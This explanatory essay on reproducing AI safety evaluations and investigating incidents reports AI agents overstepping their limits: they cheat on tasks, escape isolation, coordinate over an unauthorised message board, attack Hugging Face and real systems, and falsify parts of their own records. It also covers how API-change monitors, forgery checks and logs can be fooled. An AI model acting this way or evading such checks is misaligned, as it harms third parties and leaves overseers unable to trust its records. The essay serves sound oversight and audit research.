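All three estimates come from the same test data, so two auditors could agree on what happened in every transcript and still publish results that differ by a factor of more than 20. Extra runs would not resolve the difference. Discarding the attempts has its own drawback, because it left METR without data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an auditor who used different instructions might get a different result even with the same grading rule.

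Auditors need new runs to check the effects of prompts and scaffolds. Gringras presented the same test items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions, and the safety score changed by about 5 to 20 points. Part of that gap may come from grading, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. To separate such effects, auditors should change one element at a time.

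Evaluators also can't use a protocol's measured effect on one model to correct another model's score. On a test of sycophancy, a scaffold that splits a task among several model calls lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### A changed system behind the same name

An auditor who uses a hosted model can test statistically whether it has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether an endpoint, the address through which software reaches a hosted model, serves the same model as a trusted copy:

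1. Collect responses to the same prompts from the trusted copy and the endpoint, with the same settings.
2. Measure how similar two responses to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the distance between the sources: the average similarity within the trusted copy's responses, plus the average within the endpoint's, minus twice the average between the two.
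4. Shuffle the labels that show which source each response came from, and recalculate the distance many times. If shuffled data rarely give a distance as large as the real one, the sources probably differ.

Suppose two responses from the trusted copy match at 10 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 12, and a response from the trusted copy matches one from the endpoint at 9. The distance is 10 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 4. If both sources served the same model, the three averages would differ only by chance and the distance would be close to zero.

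With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had published. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share the work with any provider before publication.

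An auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with. The auditor can use the endpoint's earlier responses instead, but only if someone saved them during the first audit.

Token probabilities contain more information than text, so tests that use them can be cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They calculated how much each token's mean log probability changed from one period to the next, then averaged the absolute changes across tokens. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

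Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once between two audits three months apart. The true figure may be lower, because the team could not confirm the changes. Two providers did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two others said they could not share details.

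In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the output text, because most endpoints don't return token probabilities. They look for very short prompts that produce more than one first token at temperature zero, which happens when two tokens are almost tied. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens disappears from later samples. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token.

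A service that resells access to models may also substitute another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and treats the fraction of diverted requests as a quantity to estimate. To raise an event rate from 2% to 12% through dilution, the service would have to divert at least 10% of requests, even if the substitute produced the event every time. If an audit rules out diversion on that scale, dilution can't fully explain the increase.

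### The detection floor

These tests have to distinguish a changed model from the numerical nondeterminism of an unchanged one. Some of this noise averages out over many requests, such as fluctuations in a token's log probability caused by other requests in the same batch. But if the provider moves the model to another type of GPU, the mean itself can shift, and sending more requests won't remove that shift. An auditor therefore can't detect a change in the weights if its effect is no larger than the differences between acceptable ways of running the model.

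Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show this floor in practice in *DiFR*. They recompute a provider's output on a trusted copy of the model with the same sampling seed, and over 98% of tokens match. They set the alarm threshold by pooling results from several honest configurations. With one model, differences between two GPU types made it hard to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1, although larger changes remained clear. Detection was much better when both sides used the same GPU type. Gao and colleagues had similar difficulty telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

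Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities fluctuate most when they are far from 0 and 1, so the near-tied prompts that reveal small changes are also the most affected by rounding. Rounding noise also helps the auditor find these prompts. On a server with batch-invariant kernels, repeated requests at temperature zero would return the same token every time, so the search would probably find fewer of them.

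False alarms can be harmful because they wrongly implicate an honest provider in substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that comparing an endpoint with a single reference deployment mistakes legitimate engineering choices for fraud. Its method limits the false-alarm rate to 10% for every honest endpoint tested. *KBF* (2026) reports that its method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no alarm on 16 unchanged endpoints. But even if those 16 tests were independent, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

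An alarm also doesn't show that the model has become more or less safe. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability method can't distinguish new hardware from a new model. Auditors still need to repeat the safety test to learn whether the change affected its result.

### Selective reporting

A can mislead B by publishing only its most striking result, even if every run was carried out correctly. Suppose A tests 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the behaviour has a true rate of 4% in all of them. There is about a 25% chance that at least one scenario produces six or more events. If A publishes only that scenario, readers will expect a rate of at least 12%. When B repeats it with another 50 runs, B will see two events on average and has a 40% chance of seeing one or none.

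The same thing happens when an auditor publishes the most alarming transcripts without stating how many runs they searched to find them. B should ask A how many scenarios and runs there were, including unpublished ones. A can also rerun the published scenario. The rate should fall in the rerun if selection made it high, but it would stay high if A and B got different results because their protocols differed.

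Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the experiment, makes selection easier to spot. Gringras says it is virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation and lists 29 choices in that study that a researcher could have made differently. A preregistered plan can still be wrong, as Gringras discovered when the items registered as a sycophancy test turned out not to measure sycophancy. Gringras added a new test through an addendum and kept the old items as a control, and preregistration let readers see the correction.

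### What B must show to refute A

If A claims only that the model can behave this way, a rerun can't refute the claim, so B has to discredit A's transcripts. The single event in B's results, if genuine, confirms the claim.

To refute A's rate, B must test the same system under the same conditions and find a difference larger than the agreed margin. If the true rate were exactly 12%, B would have only a 1.3% chance of seeing one event or none in 50 runs. But 12% is A's estimate, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%, and at a true rate of 6% that chance would be 19%. B has good evidence that the rate is below 12%, but not that A's audit was wrong.

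A's result also refutes a developer's claim that the rate is under 1%, unless A selected that result from many others, but B's result neither refutes nor supports the claim. At a rate of 1%, six or more events in 50 runs would occur in about one in 100,000 audits, and one or more events would occur in about 40% of audits.

### Official requirements

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that bring out what a model can do. The institute's summary mentions computing budgets,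 scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts, but not the number of runs.

This requirement should make tests less likely to underestimate a model, but it can make replication harder. Two evaluators can meet it with different tools and prompts. The state of the art also improves, so a higher score a year later may reflect better elicitation rather than a change in the model.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires independent external evaluations. A company can claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results, so a company claiming the second exemption needs to set a margin for how far scores can differ and still count as equivalent, and use enough test items to show that the difference falls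 within it.

The US agency NIST acknowledged in its notice on the draft AI 800-2 that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), the international network's best-practice document, doesn't cover red-team tests, in which evaluators try to get around a model's safeguards. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so auditors whose results differ have to decide for themselves how large a difference still counts as agreement.

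### Limits on outside access

Auditors can repeat each other's tests only if they have similar access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning text. An auditor with an ordinary customer account could not run the same evaluation.

Developers have reasons to restrict such access. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property, and sees value in letting developers share technical details in confidence. Token probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used them to work out parts of a model's internal design.

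METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause, because such changes can make research impossible to reproduce.

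Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold technical details and hazardous prompts, but a weaker one to withhold the number of runs, the number of events and the grading rule, which reveal little about how a model works. If a transcript is too sensitive to publish, a developer could still let a second auditor examine it under the same agreement as the first.

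## Can a harmful output be reconstructed after an incident?

An incident investigator starts with an output that has already caused harm and often has an incomplete record of what led to it, whereas an auditor can choose which prompts to run and how often. Reconstructing the output can mean any of four tasks, which need different evidence.

| Task | What investigators need | What success establishes |
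|---|---|---|
| Proving that the output occurred | An authentic record | The model did this at least once |
| Replay | The recorded tokens, the full context and the exact weights | What the model computed as it processed those tokens |
| Regeneration | The full context, the exact weights, the sampling settings, the seed and bit-exact arithmetic | These conditions lead to this output |
| Estimating how likely it was | The full context, the same model and settings, and many runs | The event rate under these conditions |

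Proof doesn't require a working copy of the model, but a working copy can't make up for a missing transcript.

### Replay and regeneration

Replaying a transcript doesn't require the original seed, because the seed only affected which tokens the decoder picked, and the transcript already contains them. A model's computation at each position depends on its weights and the tokens up to that point, so the model can process the whole recorded text in a single pass. Such a pass typically handles tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as generation, because the model processes them in parallel (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*).

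Replaying the recorded text to recover the model's internal state requires the same weights that produced the output. A later version of the model, or a copy stored at lower precision, would compute a different state from the same text. Even with the right weights, replay is only nearly exact, because processing the whole text at once can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded. These rounding errors can't change the text, because replay uses the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones.

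To reproduce an output exactly, a regeneration must match it at every token, so even the match rate of over 98% per token that Karvonen and colleagues found with a shared seed isn't enough. Suppose the chance of a match is 99% per token and independent of position. A regenerated answer of 100 tokens would match completely 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 times. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's servers and found that outputs diverged at only a small number of positions, but even one divergence makes a regeneration inexact.

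The investigator also needs the same sampling software. Hugging Face's library places a random number on a line of probabilities, as described earlier. vLLM instead adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Both methods draw from the same distribution, but they can pick different tokens from the same seed.

Without the seed, investigators can regenerate the output only by luck. If the model gave every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, it would repeat that answer about once in 38,000 runs. Most investigators would do better to look for similar behaviour and estimate how often it occurs.

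An agent's run is harder still to regenerate, because its environment also has to respond as it did before. An investigator can return the recorded tool results as long as the agent makes the same calls, but has no recorded result to return once the agent makes a different one.

### When part of the context is missing

The context includes everything the model read or wrote before the output, but users see only some of it. A replay that leaves out the rest computes the model's response to a different text.

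Hidden reasoning is often the most serious loss. The probability of an answer, given only the prompt, is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p(answer given prompt) = [sum over all reasoning texts r of p(r given prompt) × p(answer given prompt and r)]

Suppose a model writes a certain line of reasoning in 1 of 1,000 runs, gives a harmful answer in 90% of those runs, and never gives that answer otherwise. An investigator with the reasoning text would find that the answer was very likely once the model had written that line. Without the text, the investigator would see an answer with a probability of 0.09% and no apparent cause.

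Missing documents and tool results can also make an agent's response to them look spontaneous. If an agent deleted files after reading instructions to do so on a web page, and nobody saved the page, the deletion seems unprompted. Downloading the page again may return a different version. Some systems also give a model notes from earlier sessions as a form of memory, and a later session may have overwritten the notes the model had during the incident.

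### What a failed reproduction shows

If investigators rerun the model and the harmful output never appears, that is weak evidence that someone fabricated the log, unless they have good reason to think the behaviour is common. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, the probability that it never appears in 500 reruns is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

Bayes' rule shows how far this should change their minds. Let f be the probability of fabrication before the reruns, p the event rate if the log is genuine, and n the number of reruns. Assume that if the log is fabricated, the model never behaves this way. After n reruns with no events:

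probability of fabrication = f / [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^n]

Suppose the investigators start with a 10% suspicion of fabrication.

| Event rate if the log is genuine | Chance of no events in 500 reruns | Suspicion after 500 reruns | Suspicion after 3,000 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 15% | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 10% | 10% |

Whether reruns reproduce a behaviour depends almost entirely on how often it occurs, which investigators rarely know. They can't assume the rate is high just because the behaviour came to their attention. On a busy service, even a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses can come up every day, and 3,000 reruns would still probably miss it.

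The calculation also assumes that the reruns use the full original context. If they leave out a document that triggered the behaviour, the event rate in the reruns could be zero even though the log is genuine. If 500 reruns produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 0.6%, and this bound applies only to the conditions of the reruns.

Reproducing a harmful output shows that the model can behave this way, which makes a log of the incident more believable. It doesn't prove that the log is authentic, because someone could still have invented that particular transcript.

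### Checking a disputed output against the model

An investigator with the model's weights can check whether the recorded tokens are ones the model would have produced, which is a more direct test than rerunning the model. The investigator can use this test when a user may have invented a harmful answer to embarrass a company, or when a company may have replaced a harmful answer in its records with a harmless one.

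Without a seed, the investigator can calculate the probability of the text under the model, usually expressed as the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The value of −ln p is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.001. If the average is much higher than in text known to come from the model, the text probably came from somewhere else.

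A forged text can pass this test if its tokens are about as predictable as genuine ones. Karvonen and colleagues showed this by adjusting the temperature of a compressed version of a model until its outputs had the same average as the original's. The test then did little better than chance.

With the seed, the investigator can check each pick. For software that adds random numbers to the scores, their method works as follows:

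1. Feed the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model and compute the score z of every possible token at each position.
2. Use the seed to recreate the random number g that the software added to each score, multiplied by the temperature T.
3. Find the token with the highest total, which is the one the software should have picked.
4. Subtract the recorded token's total from the highest total. The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same.
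5. Average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from honest runs.

gap = (z_expected + T × g_expected) − (z_recorded + T × g_recorded)

In the earlier example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Why" had scores of 2, 1 and 0, with T = 1. If the random numbers are 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the totals are 2.3, 2.2 and 0.5, so the software should have picked "Sorry". If the log contains "Sure" instead, a rounding difference between two machines might explain the mismatch, because the total for "Sure" is only 0.1 lower. Rounding almost certainly can't explain a log that contains "Why", whose total is 1.8 lower than that of "Sorry".

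For software that picks tokens using a line of probabilities, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely the seed is to produce the recorded token, allowing for rounding. In the earlier example, rounding moved the boundary between "Sorry" and "Sure" past the seed's number. Either of those tokens could therefore be genuine, but "Why" could not. They flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold, which they set using ordinary traffic to limit false alarms.

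The test needs a lot of text because of numerical noise. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a wrong seed, or a model compressed to 4 bits, after 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes in precision took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered system often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. For some changes, the test needs 5 to 10 times as much text without the seed. The investigator's own software can also make the result less clear. When the researchers ran one unaltered model through a different software library, the largest gaps were about as big as those from a deliberate reduction in precision.

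A disputed answer may be only a sentence long, and a forger may have changed only one word. An average over thousands of tokens could hide that change, so the investigator should also look for unusually large gaps at individual tokens. Even this check would probably miss the change if the model scored the original word and its replacement almost equally.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text at the time in question. A dishonest company could try different seeds until the model gave a harmless answer, then log that answer with its seed. A test that compares stored internal states without checking sampling is even easier to defeat, because anyone with the weights can write a text and compute matching states afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues therefore distinguish "reconstructability" from "generation authenticity".

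Rinberg and colleagues deal with this by assuming a secure log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Proving that an output occurred therefore still depends on who controlled the log, and outsiders without the weights have to trust someone else to run the check.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

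Proving that the attack occurred was the easiest task, because Hugging Face had published its own timeline. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning text, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. These records let them trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of that activity. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 86–97% and 95–99.8%, so the sample supports the first figure and supports the second slightly less firmly.

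OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators received the larger set on their third visit, and only then could they work out how the agents' large joint projects had developed.

Even the larger set of transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and others lost segments when an agent's working environment reset. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but had no record of sending, because the reset had returned its memory to an earlier state. METR could identify the agent as the author, but the reasoning behind those messages was lost. An earlier message board had disappeared completely on July 6, a few days before the attack, when OpenAI replaced the system that stored it.

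The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, which made it harder to establish who had influenced whom. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record. They had apparently done so only in small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Replay would not reveal these falsehoods, because it recomputes the model's response to the recorded text without checking whether the text is true.

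The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages. These agents missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When they searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, they returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

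GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### The model nobody could run

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. When the report came out on August 26, 2026, METR could not query HPIM, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

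The investigators therefore couldn't replay HPIM's transcripts, regenerate its outputs or estimate its event rate. They could still query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may behave differently from the model behind most of the attack.

The share of agents that joined the attack can't be used to estimate how often a new group of HPIM agents would launch a similar attack. The transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The agents also recruited one another, and of 533 that were already active on the board, over 90% joined. Statistically, this is closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones.

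The causes are also uncertain. METR points to the many ExploitGym tasks that cannot be solved as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This explanation fits the transcripts, but testing it would require new runs with solvable tasks, or with no way for agents to communicate. The reasoning texts show that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Without the weights, nobody can check how well those texts reflect the computation behind the agents' actions.

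The investigators also could not test the transcripts against HPIM's probabilities. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and METR saw no sign that it had. An independent check using the weights and the original seeds could have reduced the need to rely on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to encrypt a model that had just taken part in an attack, but encryption does not delete the weights, so they may still exist. Replay would be much safer than new runs because the model would only process old text and take no actions.

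### Objections and the investigators' defence

Critics objected to the lack of access to HPIM and to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident it had taken part in. They also thought the team was too small and its remit too narrow. OpenAI had limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13 and to seven agreed questions. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

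Critics objected most strongly to OpenAI's control over publication. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some critics argued that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access aren't independent.

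METR acknowledges part of this. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions, and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also say that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and that they could not have analysed so much material in the time without AI.

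The criticisms mainly weaken findings that something was absent. METR found few signs that agents tried to hide their actions from humans, but an unreliable search of incomplete transcripts could have missed some, and METR says it can't exclude stronger examples. The findings that the message board existed and the attack happened are more secure. Several records support them, so neither OpenAI's edits nor mistakes by the analysis agents are likely to overturn them.

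### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has since agreed to investigate incidents at Anthropic on broader terms. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

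SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that finding all four took a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so replaying it would require that version's weights, not the released model's.

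Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, 2026. If the eight weeks began then, they will end in early November. As of October 7, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

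## Is explaining one output the same as explaining the distribution?

An investigator who has a harmful output and the model that wrote it will usually want to know why the model wrote it. Explaining the output distribution gives only part of the answer, because a sampled output also depends on a random draw. For a single token:

probabilities = network(context)

token = decoder(probabilities, draw)

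The context here includes settings such as temperature, because they also affect the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal also describe a whole response as a sample from a distribution before the random number generator has a seed, and as an ordinary function of its inputs once the seed is known.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network, for example by tracing its activations (the numbers its layers produce) or working out how much each part of the context contributed to a token's score. These methods explain the probabilities but not the draw, because the network has already computed the probabilities when the decoder picks a token. In the earlier example with three opening tokens, the activations are identical whether the decoder then picks "Sorry" or "Sure", so a researcher could explain the score of "Sure" just as thoroughly in a run where the model refused.

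How much this matters depends on the probability of the output:

- **0.9:** The network's computation explains most of what happened. The draw only had to avoid the other 10%.
- **0.5:** The draw was a coin toss. Whatever in the context favoured this output, the same computation would have led to something else half the time.
- **0.001:** The draw was about as unlikely as ten heads in a row. Researchers may be able to explain why the probability was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a billion, and this may be the fault the developer needs to fix. They can't explain from the network why it happened in this run.

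The network's output probabilities explain totals across many runs much better than they explain single outputs. In a million runs with the same context, an output with a probability of 0.001 will appear about 1,000 times, give or take about 30. A developer who understands that probability can explain nearly everything about the total, but a user who received one of those outputs may still ask why they got it.

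### Four accounts of chance events

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a chance event, such as the decay of a particular atom, can be explained. A language model samples its tokens using numbers from a deterministic algorithm, so someone with the seed can trace each token to the number that selected it. But that number has nothing to do with the meaning of the text, so the philosophers' question still applies.

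Suppose an agent reads a web page and then gives a harmful answer. The probability of that answer was 1 in 1,000 with the page in the agent's context and would have been 1 in 100,000 without it.

Carl Hempel held that an explanation should show that the event was to be expected, so where the relevant laws are statistical, the known facts must make the event highly probable. By this standard, an investigator can explain an output that had a probability of 0.9, but not one that had a probability of 0.5 or 0.001. If a harmful answer appeared in one run out of 1,000, even an investigator with the weights, the full context and a perfect understanding of the network could not explain why that run produced it, only why the other 999 did not.

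A well-known counterexample to Hempel's standard is the disease paresis. Untreated syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it. Similarly, the web page seems to belong in the explanation of the harmful answer, even though the answer remained unlikely. Hempel's standard works better when the event to be explained is at least one harmful answer across many runs. In 10,000 runs with the web page, the probability of that event is over 99.99%, so he would accept an explanation of why the problem appeared at all.

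Wesley Salmon replied that a factor can explain an event by changing its probability, however low the probability remains. The web page qualifies because it made the harmful answer 100 times as likely. Factors that made the event less likely also belong in the explanation, so a safety instruction that halved the probability would count, even though the model still gave the answer. Salmon also wanted explainers to keep dividing cases into narrower groups until no relevant factor was left out. Doctors can't do this for paresis because they don't know all the factors. An investigator who has the weights, settings and full context can calculate a token's probability almost exactly, which leaves only the random draw unaccounted for.

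Peter Railton also accepted explanations of improbable events, but he wanted a mechanism. On his account, the explainer derives the event's probability from how the process works, then adds that the event happened. This closely matches the division between network and draw. Railton also requires more than Salmon does. An investigator who only compares rates with and without the web page has found a relevant factor, but Railton would also want to know how the page changed the token scores.

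In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher Lewis argues that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. A car crash may have an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver in its history, and people who each name a different one as "the cause" don't necessarily disagree. Similarly, the person who wrote the web page, the developer who trained the model and the engineer who chose the temperature could all have contributed to one harmful answer.

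Lewis counts something as a cause of a chance event if the event would have been much less probable without it. The web page passes this test. A sentence that raised the probability from 0.0009 to 0.001 would not, although Salmon would still count it as relevant. Lewis also accepts negative information as explanatory, such as the finding that a suspicious coincidence did not involve a plot. By the same reasoning, an investigator who shows that nobody planted an instruction in the context has explained something about the harmful answer.

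Lewis distinguishes plain questions ("Why did the model give the harmful answer?") from contrastive ones ("Why did it give the harmful answer rather than refuse?"). According to Lipton, Lewis requires a contrastive explanation to cite a cause of the actual event that would not have caused the alternative, had it occurred. For a chance event, Lewis thinks only the plain question has an answer, because everything before the random draw would have been the same if the model had refused.

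This rule is hard to apply to the web page. The page made the harmful answer much more likely and a refusal slightly less likely, so it arguably caused the answer and would not have caused a refusal. But the model avoids the harmful answer in 999 of 1,000 runs with the same page, so the page can't explain why this run was the exception. The random draw can explain it, because the number drawn led to the harmful answer and would not have led to a refusal. The draw correctly answers the contrastive question, but knowing this doesn't help anyone make the model safer.

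Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, objects that Lewis's distinction doesn't fully remove the difficulty. The paper argues that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason if its chance was already fixed at some earlier time. For a single token, that time is after the network has computed the probabilities and before the decoder samples from them.

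Railton's account is probably the best model for an incident report because it lets investigators explain an improbable output without pretending that it was likely. The report would give the output's probability, explain how the context and the network produced that probability, and state that random sampling then selected the output. Hempel's requirement would rule out explaining the rare failures that investigators most need to understand.

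### Would the model have written this without that sentence?

People affected by an incident often ask whether it would have happened if one thing had been different. Courts ask this too. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that in medical malpractice cases, the injury must be one that would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care. For a language model, the question might be whether it would have given the same harmful answer without a particular sentence in its context.

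If an investigator deletes the sentence and runs the model many times, the results show how often new runs produce the answer, but not whether the original run would still have produced it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. Rerunning the model without the sentence is an intervention. A counterfactual concerns the original run, so the investigator has to change the sentence and keep that run's randomness the same.

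Holding the randomness fixed requires an assumption about how the decoder draws tokens. Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the decoder picks B. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04.

If the decoder laid the probabilities along a line in the order A, B, C, then B originally covered 0.5 to 0.8, and a draw of 0.55 would have picked B. After the edit, A covers the line up to 0.6, so the same draw picks A, even though the edit made B more likely.

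Gumbel-max sampling gives a different answer. It draws a separate random number for every token:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Add a random number g = −ln(−ln u) to each, where u is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each token. These values of g follow a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Pick the token with the highest total.
4. To find the counterfactual token, keep every g, use the probabilities after the edit and pick the highest total again.

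The first three steps pick each token with exactly the right probability. In the example, the edit multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 1.2, so both totals rise by ln 1.2, or 0.18. C's probability falls to a fifth, so its total falls by 1.61. B had the highest total before the edit, so it must still have the highest afterwards, whatever the random numbers were.

| How the draw works | Chance that the token would still have been B |
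|---|---|
| Line in the order A, B, C, with a known draw of 0.55 | 0% |
| Line in the order A, B, C, with an unknown draw | 67% |
| Line in the order B, A, C, with an unknown draw | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% |
| A new draw, unrelated to the original | 36% |

After the edit, 67% of the part of the line that B originally covered still belongs to B, and the third between 0.5 and 0.6 now belongs to A. Each of these methods gives A, B and C the same probabilities as the other methods do, both before the edit and after it, so no number of reruns could show which method gives the right counterfactual.

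Oberst and Sontag made this point about models of patients with sepsis, used to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. In one of their numerical examples, changing the order of the outcomes on the line changes the counterfactual outcome. Under one order, the outcome switches to one that the new treatment makes less likely, even though the original outcome is as likely as before.

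### Arguments for and against Gumbel-max

Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it rules out such switches, a property they call counterfactual stability. An edit can change the outcome from B to A only if it increases A's probability by a larger factor than B's. Gumbel-max also doesn't depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens, an order unrelated to what the model has learned.

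Ravfogel and colleagues add a mathematical argument. It assumes that the decoder adds a random number to each token's fixed score and picks the token with the highest total, a model of choice that comes from a 1927 theory of human judgement. If the random numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, and there are at least three tokens, only the Gumbel distribution gives the softmax probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods also satisfy counterfactual stability and may give different counterfactuals.

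Gumbel-max also favours the conclusion that an edit made no difference. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of counterfactual always raises the probability of the observed token. In the example, B has a 36% chance in a new run but a 100% chance in the counterfactual. An investigator who relied on Gumbel-max alone could therefore understate how much a sentence contributed to a harmful output. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses recovered noise to adjust how closely the new text follows the original. That is convenient for editing, but it shows that some of the similarity comes from the method.

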